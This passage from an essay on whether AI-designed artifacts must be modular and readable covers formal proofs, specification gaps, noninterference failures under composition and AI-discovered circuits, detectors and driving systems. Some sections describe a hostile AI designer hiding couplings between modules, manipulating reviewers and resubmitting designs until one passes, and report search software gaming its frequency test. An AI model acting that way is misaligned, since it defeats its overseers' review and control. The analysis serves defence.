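Tegmark and Omohundro would apply the same division of labour to everything a powerful AI system does. People, with AI assistance, would write the specifications. AI systems would discover the algorithms, write the code and prove that the code meets its specification, but would not be allowed to write the proof checker. Secure hardware would then run only code with a valid proof. A DNA synthesizer, for example, would not operate without a proof that its task met the safety rules. The AI system's honesty would not matter for any property in the specification, because a false statement has no valid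 proof.

Proponents of whole-system proof argue that nothing weaker than a proof is enough. A computer has a finite number of states, so if no proof of a safety property exists, there must be some way to violate the property, and a sufficiently capable AI system may find it. This reasoning applies to a mathematical model of the computer, which may leave out the heat a real computer leaks, the measurable time it takes and the physical damage it can suffer.

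In 2023, Tegmark and Omohundro considered writing the code and the proof to be the two really hard steps. AI systems have since done both for a proof checker. The need for this work arose in July 2026, when Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about whole numbers. It was invalid, but Lean's kernel accepted it because of a bug. An outdated version of a separate checker accepted it too, because of a different bug, as Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura (2026), explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*.

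Claude, closely supervised by Joachim Breitner of Lean's development organization, then wrote a new checker, con-leche, and a proof that it is consistent. The official kernel checked this proof, but bugs could remain in the compiler used to build con-leche (de Moura 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*). When the Riemann proof appeared, people used con-leche to check it (Breitner 2026, *Riemann con leche*). An AI system has done what Tegmark and Omohundro would have forbidden, although the case for trusting the result still rests partly on an older checker.

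Checking a large proof can also take a lot of computing resources. Anthropic asked a mathematician to examine its 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) reports that the mathematician's computer ran out of memory, and that the check succeeded only on a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

Later work in this school aims to prove less. Dougherty (2025), in *beliefs about formal methods and ai safety*, calls proving properties of the neural network inside an AI system a "nonstarter". The best recent attempt scaled too poorly with network size, even on toy problems. Dougherty instead favours letting an AI system affect the world only through code that the system can prove meets a specification written by its overseers, and treats such proofs as one of several layers of defence.

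### Wrong and incomplete specifications

A proof guarantees only what its specification covers. Dougherty distinguishes whether the code meets its specification, which a proof establishes, from whether the specification matches the world, which it does not.

Xena shows how easily the second gap can arise. A short Lean definition appears to state Fermat's Last Theorem, that *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ never equals *c*ⁿ for whole numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n* with *n* at least 3. But Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean accepts the definition anyway, and the error would show only when every attempt at a proof failed.

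Some specifications are too long to inspect so easily. The company Axiom used AI to prove the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of a large class of symmetries. According to Xena, about 5,600 lines of definitions determine what the formal statement means, and Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully. Under Chlipala's argument, a reader can skip the lemmas used to prove a theorem but still has to check all the definitions used in its statement.

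Xena considers Axiom's proof the best evidence that the statement is right, since a wrong definition would probably have made the statement false. End-to-end verification catches omissions in intermediate specifications, but it can't reveal that the final one is true yet too weak. The proof of *median* exposed the incomplete contract for *sort*, but if *sort* were the finished product, no other proof would depend on that contract and fail.

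A certificate may also cover less than a reader expects. Of the 290 OpenAI results that came with Lean code, Xena found about 38 where the code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did, but a reader who saw that a paper came with accepted Lean code could have assumed it did.

Incomplete specifications can still rule out a great deal. In *Subversion-Resistance for Free from Formal Verification*, Chlipala (2026) imagines an internet service that adds positive numbers, whose specification requires only that its outputs be positive. Attackers who could run arbitrary code on the service could make it return zero, so a proof that it never does rules out every such attack, including ones nobody has invented yet. The people writing the specification do not need to list these attacks.

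With the same proof, the service could still return a wrong positive number. It might also reveal secrets through its response time, a problem that Chlipala acknowledges people can overlook. In *Automatic Programming Should Be More Like SQL*, Chlipala lists security, privacy, ease of maintenance and usability as particularly easy to misspecify, and expects people to keep revising specifications after they start using the software.

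### Requirements that resist formal statement

Some requirements are clear but laborious to formalize. Computational Complexity's *Complexity and Lean* (2026) describes a computer that repeats a fast calculation a moderate number of times and combines the answers with simple operations. The whole calculation is obviously still fast, but proving that in Lean is very complicated. This difficulty may not last, since OpenAI had published a Lean proof of a much deeper result in the same area before the post appeared. The post's author added that readers could perhaps ignore the whole post.

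AI systems can't remove the difficulty in the same way when people disagree about what they want. Dougherty expects any formal specification of human values to contain loopholes that a powerful optimizer would exploit, and is skeptical even of specifications for mechanical engineering. Dougherty prefers to verify pure functions, which are programs whose only effect is to return an answer determined by their inputs. By Dougherty's account, Omohundro would rather try to close the gap between the specification and the world.

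Researchers at Ink & Switch are also working on that gap. In an online notebook on mathematical guarantees for AI safety, they treat modelling as the first problem to solve. They develop a notation for systems that change over time and partly by chance, and apply it to an industrial gas supply chain, a fleet of trucks and a semiconductor factory. A proof about such a model protects people only to the extent that the model matches the real system.

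For machine designs, this weakens the case for leaving the inside unreadable. A reviewer who can follow how a machine works may notice that a part will overheat, even if nobody thought to include temperature in the specification. A proof checker can't detect this problem because it only checks the proof that the design meets its specification.

### Correcting a design that nobody can read

People would correct an unreadable but verified design by changing the specification and asking an AI system for a new design and proof. Tegmark and Omohundro propose governing changes to the rules with "meta-contracts", which might require a particular voting procedure before anyone could alter a safety rule.

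Changing verified software used to take a lot of work. According to University of Washington lecture slides, the verified operating-system kernel seL4 needed a 200,000-line proof for 9,000 lines of code, and changing one communication mechanism took 17% of the proof effort. AI systems that write proofs should reduce this effort, and modular proofs can confine the work to the parts that changed, even if no person reads the proofs.

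A fault that the specification does not mention is harder to deal with. Without readable rules like those Meng and Jackson propose, someone who dislikes what a program does has to turn the complaint into a precise requirement and rely on an AI system to satisfy it. If the AI system is untrustworthy, each new version of the program gives it another chance to change anything the specification leaves open, and people could not find such a change by comparing the old and new code.

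## The case against relying on modules: faults lie between the parts

A design can fail even when every module does what its contract specifies. Critics of relying on modules think the most serious faults are of this kind, and a person who reads one module at a time would miss them. Readable modules would still let people compare an old design with a new one.

### When every part works

NASA lost the Mars Polar Lander in 1999 as it approached the planet's surface. Each of its three legs had a sensor that signaled when the leg touched the ground, and the onboard software was designed to shut down the engines in response. Most likely, the sensors also gave false signals as the legs unfolded during the descent, and the software shut down the engines too early. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) point out in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that the legs and the software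 both performed correctly. The software engineers had built what they were asked for, assuming that a signal meant the lander had touched down.

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has long argued that safety is a property of the whole system. An inspector can judge how reliably a valve will open and close by examining it alone, but a plant's safety depends on how the valve interacts with the other equipment, and often on the plant's surroundings. Dulac and colleagues add that most accidents involving software come from a misunderstanding of what the software should do, with the code working exactly as its programmers intended.

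A reviewer who compared complete contracts for the Polar Lander's legs and software would have found that the software relied on a signal coming only after touchdown, which the legs did not guarantee. But to write those contracts, somebody would have had to know enough about both parts to realize that the unfolding legs might disturb the sensors while the software was reading them.

Specifying an interface is also not enough if nothing enforces it. NASA lost another spacecraft, the Mars Climate Orbiter, in the same year, after ground software supplied thruster data in English units instead of metric. The project had a written specification for its software interfaces and a well-defined testing process, according to the programming magazine Dr. Dobb's. An automatic check that rejected data in the wrong units could have caught the error.

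The computer scientist Peter Ladkin notes that whether a failure counts as a component failure or an interaction failure depends on how someone divides the system. If NASA's engineers had treated the Polar Lander's leg sensors and landing software as one module for detecting touchdown, the fault would have been inside it. A test of that module with the legs unfolding might well have revealed the fault. So some faults between parts are a reason to move a module boundary, and any count of such faults depends on where the boundaries were.

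Dividing decisions among people carries a similar risk. Dulac and colleagues cite safety researcher Jens Rasmussen's analysis of the 1987 Zeebrugge ferry disaster. Separate groups made decisions about the ship's design and operation, the harbour, the cargo, the passengers and the timetable. Each decision may have been reasonable by itself, but none of the groups knew how their decisions affected the others'. Five specialists who each reviewed one module of the 40-part machine could also miss how the modules affect each other.

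### Perrow's argument and his remedy

The sociologist Charles Perrow developed a more pessimistic theory after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. It concerns systems that are both interactively complex and tightly coupled. Interactive complexity means that parts can interact in unexpected ways that operators can't see or can't immediately understand. Tight coupling means that a change in one part rapidly affects many others. In a system with both properties, small failures combine unexpectedly and spread before the operators can work out what is happening. Perrow called the results "normal accidents" because he thought they were inevitable. He concluded that people should not build such systems where an accident would be extremely serious.

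Perrow (2011) nevertheless recommends modules in *Software Failures, Security, and Cyberattacks*, arguing that engineers can test modules in isolation and then test their interfaces, whereas they can test an integrated design only as a whole. Modules also keep errors from spreading, and an attacker who gets into one module can't easily reach the rest. Perrow accepts that an integrated design is often cheaper and faster to build, because it needs no complicated interfaces and its functions can share components.

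Perrow's evidence comes mainly from work by Alan MacCormack and colleagues, who measured how far a change to one component of a program affects the others. They found that changes spread less in open-source programs than in comparable commercial ones. After developers rewrote the Mozilla web browser to make it less complex, it was more modular than a version of Linux. This suggests that a team can make a program modular on purpose, as a modularity requirement would demand. Perrow infers from this work that modular programs resist attacks better. MacCormack and colleagues did not discuss that question, and their measurements concern changes to a design.

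Dulac and colleagues agree with Perrow about the two dangerous properties but reject his claim that accidents are inevitable. In their view, he reached this conclusion because he considered only one remedy, redundancy, which adds complexity. At the Fermi reactor in Michigan in 1966, for example, a piece of zirconium installed as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. Dulac and colleagues prefer remedies that simplify a system, including decoupling, and argue that the resulting designs can usually achieve the same basic goals.

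Air traffic control is their example of successful decoupling. It divides the sky into sectors and each flight into phases, and strictly limits how controllers hand aircraft to one another. Controllers also keep aircraft far enough apart to leave time to correct a mistake. These boundaries hold while the system is running, whereas a division that exists only in documents or source code may not.

### Secrets that leak only in combination

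The two Mars losses involved an unstated assumption and a broken interface. But for some security properties, engineers can prove that each module has the property and still build a system that lacks it. The best-known example is noninterference, which requires that nothing secret users do can affect what public users see. Daryl McCullough examined whether such properties still hold when systems are joined in *Noninterference and the composability of security properties* (1988).

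A small example uses single bits and the operation ⊕, which gives 0 if two bits are the same and 1 if they differ. Component A picks a random bit *k* and shows it to the secret side of the system. The secret side then sends A a bit *h*, and A publishes *h* ⊕ *k*. If whoever chose *h* ignored *k*, the published bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so it reveals nothing about *h*.

Component B holds a secret bit *m*. When it receives *k*, it sends back *m* ⊕ *k*. B never publishes anything, so it can't leak the secret by itself. But if an engineer connects B to A, then A receives *h* = *m* ⊕ *k* and publishes (*m* ⊕ *k*) ⊕ *k*, which equals *m*:

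| Secret *m* | Random *k* | B sends *h* = *m* ⊕ *k* | A publishes *h* ⊕ *k* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The published bit now always equals the secret. Two reviewers could correctly conclude that neither component leaks anything on its own. A contract for A could forbid *h* from depending on *k*, but its author would first have to anticipate a component that behaves like B.

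McLean (1994), in *A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets*, explains why the usual rules for combining contracts do not apply to secrecy. A promise to stay at or below 5 volts applies to each run separately, so one run at 9 volts breaks it. Secrecy depends on which runs are possible, so it is harmless for A to publish a 1 when *h* is 1 as long as A could also have published a 1 when *h* was 0.

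Removing possible runs can therefore destroy secrecy. If a programmer replaces A's random bit with a constant 0, everything A does was already possible before, yet it now publishes *h* itself. The chain of proofs that Chlipala uses to verify a whole system would still succeed after this change. Those proofs show that each layer adds no new behaviour to the layer above, so secrecy of this kind needs a separate proof.

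Some versions of noninterference do survive composition. McLean compares several of them under cascade, where one system's outputs feed another and nothing comes back, and under feedback, where each system can affect the other. The table shows whether the combined system keeps a property that both systems have.

| Property | Requirement | In a cascade | With feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separability | Any possible secret behaviour can occur with any possible public behaviour | Survives | Survives |
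| Noninference | Removing all secret inputs and outputs from a run leaves another possible run | Survives | Survives |
| Generalized noninterference | Any secret inputs can occur with any possible public behaviour, though secret outputs may have to change | Survives | Depends on the systems |

Component A has generalized noninterference, because for any *h* and any published bit, some value of *k* makes the two compatible. It lacks separability, because *h* and *k* together determine the published bit. A reviewer who required separability would reject A without seeing B. McCullough's proposal, restrictiveness, is also preserved under composition, but McLean considers separability simpler.

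Another remedy is to restrict how modules connect. Zakinthinos and Lee (1995) proved that noninterference survives composition without feedback, and described a way to preserve it when systems are joined with feedback. A modularity requirement could include either remedy, but stricter properties exclude some harmless designs. In lecture slides, Bishop (2009) describes strong noninterference, which allows a secret output only if a secret input caused it. Systems with this property compose safely, but it forbids a system that copies public data into a secret file, even though this reveals no secret.

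The problem also affects tools that programmers use. In *Compositional Information-flow Security for Interactive Systems*, Rafnsson and Sabelfeld study a condition enforced by Jif, SPARK Examiner and several other security tools, which allows a program to stop producing public output because of a secret. Suppose one program prints 0 if a secret bit is 0 and otherwise runs forever without printing anything, while another does the same with 1. Each program satisfies the condition, but if a computer runs both, alternating between them, the digit that appears is the secret bit. Rafnsson and Sabelfeld show that a stricter condition, under which secrets may not affect progress either, still holds when programs that satisfy it are combined.

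Attackers have exploited insecure combinations of individually secure components in web browsers and network protocols, according to *Secure Composition of Systems and Policies*. A reviewer therefore has to check whether each security property in a module's contract still holds when the module is combined with others.

### Problems that are hard to divide

All of this assumes that somebody can find a good way to divide the artifact into modules. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, argues in *Interfaces as a Scarce Resource* that this is often difficult and expensive. He uses "interface" to mean anything that translates between how a system works and what people want from it.

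His first example is a refrigerator that belonged to the design writer Don Norman. It had one thermostat and one cooling mechanism, but its two controls were labelled "freezer" and "refrigerator", which made the compartments seem independent. One control set the thermostat and the other divided the cold air between the compartments, so each affected both temperatures. The manufacturer had saved money by sharing components and then added labels that described a more modular machine.

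Good labels would have been enough for a refrigerator, because it is simple inside. Wentworth argues that complicated systems, such as contract law or a large program, need human experts to translate, and that the high pay of lawyers, accountants and programmers shows that such translation is scarce. Even two experts may fail to understand each other. Wentworth once heard a designer and an engineer argue for half an hour about putting something at the top of a web page. They disagreed because the designer's tools built pages from the bottom up, so nothing else had to move, while the engineer's tools built them from the top down, so everything else had to move.

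Perrow gives a higher-stakes example, in which companies increasingly connected the software that controls power stations and chemical plants to ordinary office programs, so faults in the office programs could threaten the control systems. One expert told him in 2008 that only about 100 people in the United States understood both kinds of system. A modularity requirement would create demand for reviewers who understand both sides of every interface between two fields.

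In a later essay that he described as a deliberately one-sided rant, Wentworth attacked problem factorization, the practice of splitting a problem into pieces small enough that nobody working on one has to understand the whole. He cited an experiment by Ought in which people worked on a programming puzzle one after another, each for only a few minutes, and left notes for the next person. A participant told him that the notes were mostly useless and that people kept repeating work until somebody ignored the notes and solved the whole puzzle alone.

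Wei Dai, a computer scientist who writes about AI risk, objected that Wentworth relied too heavily on experience with human organisations. Employees have different interests and are expensive, while copies of one AI system might share a goal and cost little. Economic theories of why organisations are inefficient generally assume conflicting interests, so removing the conflict might remove most of the inefficiency. Wentworth replied that he had seen coordination problems in startups of about 20 people who broadly wanted the same thing. It is hard to know which piece of work caused a success or failure, even when everyone is honest.

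Other participants disagreed about how far teamwork counts as evidence. One observed that large companies accomplish things that individuals can't. Wentworth answered that a large group can do more by putting in more hours, but the question is whether it can do as much without any one person doing a very large share of the work. Another participant, an engineer, doubted from experience that it could. On one project, ten people had to keep explaining things to one another, because the best solution to a problem with a laser was sometimes a different algorithm. The engineer said that a hundred people with a tenth of the time each could not have done the same work.

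Wentworth accepts that some problems divide well, including many in manufacturing, and he is more optimistic about mathematics. But he claims that a method that depends on dividing every problem fails if even one important piece can't be divided.

This debate is about how to solve a problem, whereas a reviewer checks a finished solution. An AI system can work hard to find a good division and then hand over the result with its contracts. The people in Ought's experiment had only minutes and had to invent the division as they went, so their failure is weak evidence about whether reviewers can use an existing one. The engineer's example is more troubling. If a fault in the laser matters only because of the algorithm, the reviewer needs to understand both, however neatly the design separates them.

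### When an untrusted designer chooses the boundaries

An AI system that designs an artifact may also choose the module boundaries, what passes between modules and what each module's contract specifies. If its aims conflict with the reviewers', it could produce small modules that have short, accurate contracts but whose important behaviour appears only when they run together. Components A and B are a small example of this. Each is a few lines long and behaves as described.

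If the designer is hostile, the rate of accidental hidden couplings is a poor measure of the risk. Accidental couplings may be rare among the 640 uninspected pairs in the 40-part machine, but a hostile designer needs only one and can choose where to put it. Comparing independently written versions of each module, as Barstad suggests, might not expose a deliberate one, because every version could satisfy the contract.

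One response is for people, or a separate AI system, to fix the modules and interfaces in advance, rather than leaving them to the designer, and to require a reason for every connection. But they would be choosing before they knew which division suited the problem, and a poor choice could rule out good designs. They could also specify properties of the whole, such as "no secret reaches the public output", and check the assembled artifact for them, but this protects only against harms that somebody thought to specify.

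### Rejecting designs that nobody understands

A short online exchange about AI risk raised the same problem for machine blueprints. One writer considered isolating a superintelligent AI system and using it only to design machines. The writer argued that people could trust a design without trusting the designer if they had a fast and foolproof way to confirm that the blueprint was safe, but that no such method exists. A reader replied that the method would not have to work for every design, because people could accept only designs that they fully understood or that belonged to a familiar type with a known check.

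The writer doubted that this would leave anything powerful enough. The machine was supposed to help prevent a global catastrophe, and the writer knew of no such design that a person could verify in a reasonable time while a superintelligent system was trying to manipulate them. The writer also guessed that the first project to build such a system would have three months to five years before a less careful project caused a disaster. The reader's rule is far more plausible for an accounting program or a pump, because a simple design is often enough, there is usually more time, and the reviewer can insist on modules that make the design easier to understand.

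Even so, the rule can be very hard to follow for complicated machines. The Space Shuttle had more than 4,000 components whose failure could have destroyed it, although some had backups. According to Dulac and colleagues, NASA had more than 3,000 waivers in force at any time that allowed it to fly despite problems it had not completely resolved. Engineers had known for two decades that foam broke off the external fuel tank during launch, but they still did not fully understand why when foam fatally damaged the Shuttle Columbia in 2003. Dulac and colleagues nevertheless argue that requiring people to resolve every uncertainty before using a high-risk system would mean shutting most of them down.

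The rule also depends on reviewers knowing when they have understood a design. Suppose a reviewer wrongly accepts 1% of dangerous designs, and a designer may keep submitting new ones. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 dangerous designs gets through is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. A designer that learned from each rejection could raise that chance further. Limiting the number of attempts and treating a dangerous submission as a reason to stop using the designer would reduce this risk.

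None of this works unless the modularity requirement is binding. NASA's waivers show how an organisation under pressure to deliver can come to treat exceptions as normal. A company that rejects useful designs because nobody understands them may also lose business to a competitor that accepts them, unless the same rule binds both. The boundaries between modules need enforcing too, because a single hidden coupling can make a reviewer's understanding of the artifact wrong.

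## The case for leaving the design free: integrated designs perform better

Some engineers object to the modularity requirement itself, however well people enforce it, because it may rule out the best design.

### Why a restriction can't improve the best design

Let D be the set of all designs that would do a job, and let M be the modular designs among them. Let *f*(*d*) be the score of design *d*, such as an amplifier's efficiency. Every design in M is also in D, so

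max *f* over M ≤ max *f* over D.

The two sides are equal only if one of the best designs is modular. The inequality holds for any restriction on designs, even a rule that every machine must have a prime number of parts, so it doesn't show how much performance is lost by requiring modularity. The gap also depends on what *f* includes. If customers value being able to find faults and *f* reflects this, the best design overall may be modular.

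The argument is about the best possible designs, which engineers may not find. Suppose the best integrated design scores 100 and the best modular one scores 95. A search through all designs might reach only 90, while a search through just the modular ones, which has fewer designs to consider, reaches 94. The restriction helps in this case because it lowers the best available score by 5 points but reduces the search's shortfall from that best score from 10 points to 1. Which search does better in practice depends on the problem and the search method.

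### A circuit that used more than its wiring

*An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) describes an unusually free search for a circuit. Thompson used a corner of 10 by 10 cells on a field-programmable gate array, a chip in which a string of bits loaded from a computer sets what each cell does and how the cells connect. Configuring that corner takes 1,800 bits. The circuit had to tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone by holding its output at 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. It had no clock, and one cycle of either tone lasts tens of thousands of times longer than a cell takes to respond.

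A program started with 50 random strings and tried each on the real chip with ten half-second bursts of sound. It scored each circuit by the difference between its average output voltages for the two tones. The best string passed unchanged into the next generation, and the program made the other 49 by combining and mutating strings, favouring those with high scores. Over 5,000 generations, it tested at most 250,000 of the roughly 10⁵⁴² possible strings.

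The best circuit in the first generation produced a constant 5 volts whichever tone it received. After 2,800 generations, the only remaining defect was a rapid flicker on one tone, and by about generation 4,100 the output looked perfect. Some of the intermediate waveforms would have seemed "utterly absurd to a digital designer", according to Thompson. The chip's makers intended each cell to handle only zeros and ones, but a cell is physically a small group of transistors that amplifies voltages, and the search used whatever those transistors did.

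Thompson then tried to find out which cells mattered. He traced every path of wires that led to the output and found that about half the circuit had no connected path to it. Next, a program held cells at constant values, one after another, and released any cell if holding it made the circuit worse. Only 32 cells were necessary, and some of them were in the half with no connected path to the output. Holding one of these constant severely damaged the circuit's performance, even though no other cell used the value it computed. Thompson suggested that such cells affected their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic fields, but didn't establish which.

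This is a very pure example of hidden coupling. A reviewer who had only the wiring diagram would have called those cells irrelevant, and a simulation of the chip's logic would have left out their effect. Checking one cell at a time was also unreliable. Near one corner, each cell's effect was too small for the program's tests to detect, but holding all of those cells constant noticeably reduced performance. Thompson had to finish the checks by watching an oscilloscope for minutes at a time.

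The circuit depended on its surroundings too. It worked perfectly over the 10 °C range in which the population had evolved, but made occasional errors when Thompson warmed the chip with a light bulb or opened the laboratory windows on a cold evening. Moving the best circuit to another part of the same chip cut its score by about 7%. Another member of the population came within 0.1% of a perfect score in the new location, and 100 more generations of evolution restored perfect performance.

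Thompson opposed imposing modules on such a search. Human designers divide a circuit into parts and restrict how the parts interact because they can't solve equations for every piece of metal and silicon at once. A search that measures the finished circuit doesn't need those restrictions. Thompson thought the result used much less silicon than a human design would, but had no human design for the same task to compare it with, and conceded that a genius designer might prove the claim wrong. To make the circuit less fragile, Thompson proposed scoring each candidate on about ten chips at different temperatures and supply voltages, which would make the result more robust but no easier to explain.

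### Radio chips that look like QR codes

Radio chips may benefit from integrated design because their circuits and the metal shapes around them strongly affect each other. Engineers usually start from familiar shapes, such as coils and transmission lines, and adjust their dimensions. Kaushik Sengupta's group at Princeton argues in *Deep-Learning-Based Inverse-Designed Millimeter-Wave Passives and Power Amplifiers* (2023) that there is no reason to expect these shapes to be close to the best a factory could make.

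The group first trained a neural network to predict a flat metal structure's scattering parameters, which describe how much of a signal entering at each connection comes back and how much leaves through the others. A physical simulator calculates these parameters so slowly that a search can try few structures. With the neural network, a search can start from the desired parameters and consider almost any metal pattern that might produce them.

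The group used this method to design an amplifier's matching network, the structure that carries power out of the transistors with little reflection. In tests, the amplifier delivered about 47 to 89 milliwatts at frequencies from 30 to 94 GHz and converted 16% to 24.7% of its supply power into added signal power. Toohey (2026), in *AI-designed radio chips look like QR codes and beat human ones*, summarizes Sengupta's claim that the group's prototypes beat the best silicon circuits on bandwidth, power and efficiency. A newer model takes about six minutes to produce a structure that is ready for manufacture.

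Sengupta says of the designs, "Humans cannot really understand them, but they can work better" (Wireless Design Online, *AI Slashes Cost And Time For Chip Design*, 2025). The system also produces faulty arrangements, including elements that don't work, which human designers have to correct.

Yet the matching network has something close to a contract. The rest of the amplifier depends mainly on what happens at the network's connections, which engineers can measure without understanding the pattern of metal between them. Requiring modules to have narrow interfaces might allow this network, but requiring people to understand the inside of every module would forbid it. The contract could still be incomplete, for instance if the network emitted fields that disturbed a nearby circuit.

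The group has since automated more of the process. In *End-to-end RFIC Topology Synthesis and Design combining Reinforcement learning and Inverse Design* (2025), one AI method chooses the arrangement of circuits and their settings, and another designs the metal structures that connect them. The group reports that the resulting designs are often unintuitive but can avoid many of the trade-offs of known arrangements. This process still divides the work into stages, but it doesn't require the finished chip to look familiar to engineers.

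A different method at the University of Southern California shows how much the choice of search space matters. USC Viterbi's *This Algorithmic Framework Is Discovering Novel Chip Designs Never Invented Before* (2026) describes how a researcher named Chenna uses guided random search, with no neural network or training data, to shape several of a chip's metal layers, whereas the earlier Princeton work used one. USC Viterbi credits the extra layers for much of the improvement in the chips' performance and size. This is what the subset argument would suggest, because a search that may use several layers can also choose any one-layer design.

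AI systems can also design radio hardware in the conventional way. In *TACS-RF*, Nagulu (2026) had Claude use standard engineering software to design a 240 to 251 GHz transmitter. With some human direction, Claude designed a separate oscillator, frequency doubler, power drivers, antenna and matching networks, all parts a radio engineer would recognize. We can't tell from the transmitter's output of 3 to 4 milliwatts how much performance is lost by using familiar parts, because it works at far higher frequencies than the Princeton amplifier and nobody has published an unrestricted design for the same job.

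### Detectors that took months to understand

Mario Krenn's group at the Max Planck Institute for the Science of Light went further in explaining what its software had found. With physicists at LIGO, the American observatory that first detected gravitational waves, the group searched for better detectors. LIGO sends laser light along two perpendicular arms, each 4 kilometres long, and measures tiny changes in their relative length. Krenn, Drori and Adhikari (2023) calculate in *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors* that even ten mirrors and beam splitters allow more than 100 million layouts, not counting the choice of how reflective each mirror should be.

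Searching the layouts one by one was impractical, so the team designed a single template that could imitate many of them. It is a square grid of cells, each with a beam splitter or a similar device surrounded by four mirrors. Making a mirror perfectly transparent effectively removes it, so continuous adjustments to the settings can turn one layout into another. A three-by-three grid has up to 187 settings, and a five-by-five grid has up to 463. The template left the software free to find strange designs, but it also carefully organized the search space, and the search would probably have failed without that organization.

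The software ran a thousand local searches in parallel and returned most often to the better designs, while other processes removed parts that had no effect. After about 1.5 million processor-hours, it had found 50 designs that outperformed Voyager, a planned LIGO upgrade, in simulation. The team had first adjusted more than 50 of Voyager's settings for each range of frequencies, so any design that beat it needed a better layout, not just better settings.

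At the frequencies where physicists expect signals from colliding neutron stars, the best design was 4.1 times as sensitive as the adjusted Voyager on average. A detector that can pick up signals from 4.1 times as far away covers about 4.1³, or 69, times the volume of space, so it should detect about 69 times as many collisions. The average gain for supernovae was a factor of 1.6. Nobody has built any of the 50 designs, so these figures come from calculations, which include quantum noise and laser noise. The team also calculated the noise from heat in the mirrors' coatings. It was unacceptably high in designs with very short cavities between mirrors, so the team lengthened those cavities and optimized the designs again.

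The software also exploited weaknesses in its own test. The team scored each design at 100 frequencies. When it used fewer, the search found designs that were extremely sensitive at the tested frequencies and useless between them. The same thing can happen whenever software optimizes a design against the test that people will use to check it, and a reviewer who understands why a design scores well is more likely to notice.

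Rana Adhikari, a LIGO physicist, told Quanta Magazine (*AI Comes Up With Bizarre Physics Experiments. But They Work*) that the AI's first designs were incomprehensible and had no sense of symmetry. The team simplified them, then spent months working out why one was so effective. It sent light around an extra 3-kilometre ring before the light reached the detector, which probably reduced quantum noise by a principle that Russian physicists had described decades earlier but nobody had tried. Adhikari estimated that LIGO would have been 10% to 15% more sensitive from the start if its builders had known of the idea. That gain is much smaller than the simulated ones, but large for a machine that thousands of people had spent 40 years improving.

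Krenn and colleagues explain three of the designs in detail. In each, physicists can identify the part that turns a gravitational wave into a change in the light, and the cavities that filter or amplify the result. The design for neutron stars took the most work, and the team gave up a factor of two in sensitivity to simplify it. The simpler version still beat the adjusted Voyager. This is one of the few cases where engineers have measured how much performance they gave up to understand an AI system's design, although another team might have found a simplification that lost less sensitivity.

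Free searches can also produce simpler designs than human ones. Krenn's group used related software to look for a way to entangle two particles of light that had never met. Krenn was at first convinced that the software's design was wrong, because it looked nothing like the standard experiment from 1993. In fact, the design was simpler and borrowed ideas from another branch of optics. The group confirmed it mathematically, and a team led by Xiao-Song Ma at Nanjing University then built it and found that it worked.

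Krenn and colleagues expect such searches to work when a problem has an enormous number of possible designs, a reliable and fairly fast simulator, and a well-defined score. Designing a radio amplifier meets all three conditions. No single score measures what users want from a hospital's record-keeping program, so the case for leaving its design free is much weaker.

### Modular and end-to-end driving

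Self-driving cars are the largest commercial contest between modular and integrated designs, and a good score for driving is also hard to define. Engineers have traditionally built separate software for perceiving the car's surroundings, predicting what other road users will do, planning a path and controlling the wheels. In an end-to-end system, a neural network learns to turn sensor data into driving, and training adjusts the whole network together.

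Tesla defends the end-to-end approach mainly on performance. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads the company's AI software, argued in October 2025 that nobody can define a good interface between perception and planning. One of his examples was birds on the road. A driver responds differently to birds that are about to cross and birds that are staying where they are, but it is hard to decide in advance what the perception module should report about the difference. Elluswamy added that engineers can have the same network produce a three-dimensional picture of the scene or an explanation in words. Such outputs help people find faults, but a sensible explanation doesn't prove that the network steered for that reason.

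Tesla reported in late 2025 that cars using its supervised driving system travelled about seven times as far between major collisions as the average American driver. A person had to watch the road in those cars, so the figure measures the combined safety of driver and software.

Wayve, a London company, says an end-to-end system adapts easily to new cities and vehicles because engineers don't have to rewrite rules or map every street in detail. Nissan announced in 2025 that it would use Wayve's software in its driver-assistance system from the 2027 financial year. Wayve has invested in generated video to provide evidence about safety. Its GAIA-3 model, from December 2025, can show a recorded scene as it would have looked if the car had taken a different path. Engineers can then test the driving software on near-collisions that never happened, if the generated scenes are realistic.

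Mobileye, a supplier of driving systems, keeps more of the traditional divisions. It develops one perception system that uses only cameras and another that uses radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light), and it checks planned movements against explicit rules about safe distances. This separation could make safety much easier to demonstrate. Suppose each perception system makes a dangerous mistake once in 10,000 hours. If their mistakes are independent, both will make one in the same hour only about once in 100 million hours. Engineers could confirm each system's rate with tens of thousands of hours of testing, whereas confirming the combined rate directly would take hundreds of millions. But the calculation fails if the same fog or strangely shaped truck causes both systems to make mistakes.

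Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, combines integrated and modular design. In *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025), it describes components that pass learned numerical signals to one another, so that they can be trained together. The system also produces an explicit description of nearby objects and the road layout. Engineers use this description in simulations, and a separate layer of software uses it to check each proposed path before the car follows it. By the time this was published, Waymo's cars had driven more than 100 million miles without a human driver and had been in about a tenth as many serious-injury crashes as human drivers would have been over the same distance.

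These records can't show which architecture performs better, because the companies use different sensors and maps, drive on different roads and rely on human drivers to different degrees. Waymo's most persuasive evidence also comes from observing how the whole car drives, which a company with an end-to-end system could do just as well. The explicit description of the road is most valuable earlier, when a company has to decide whether a new version of its software is safe enough to start driving the miles that provide this evidence.

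### When a search produces modules unasked

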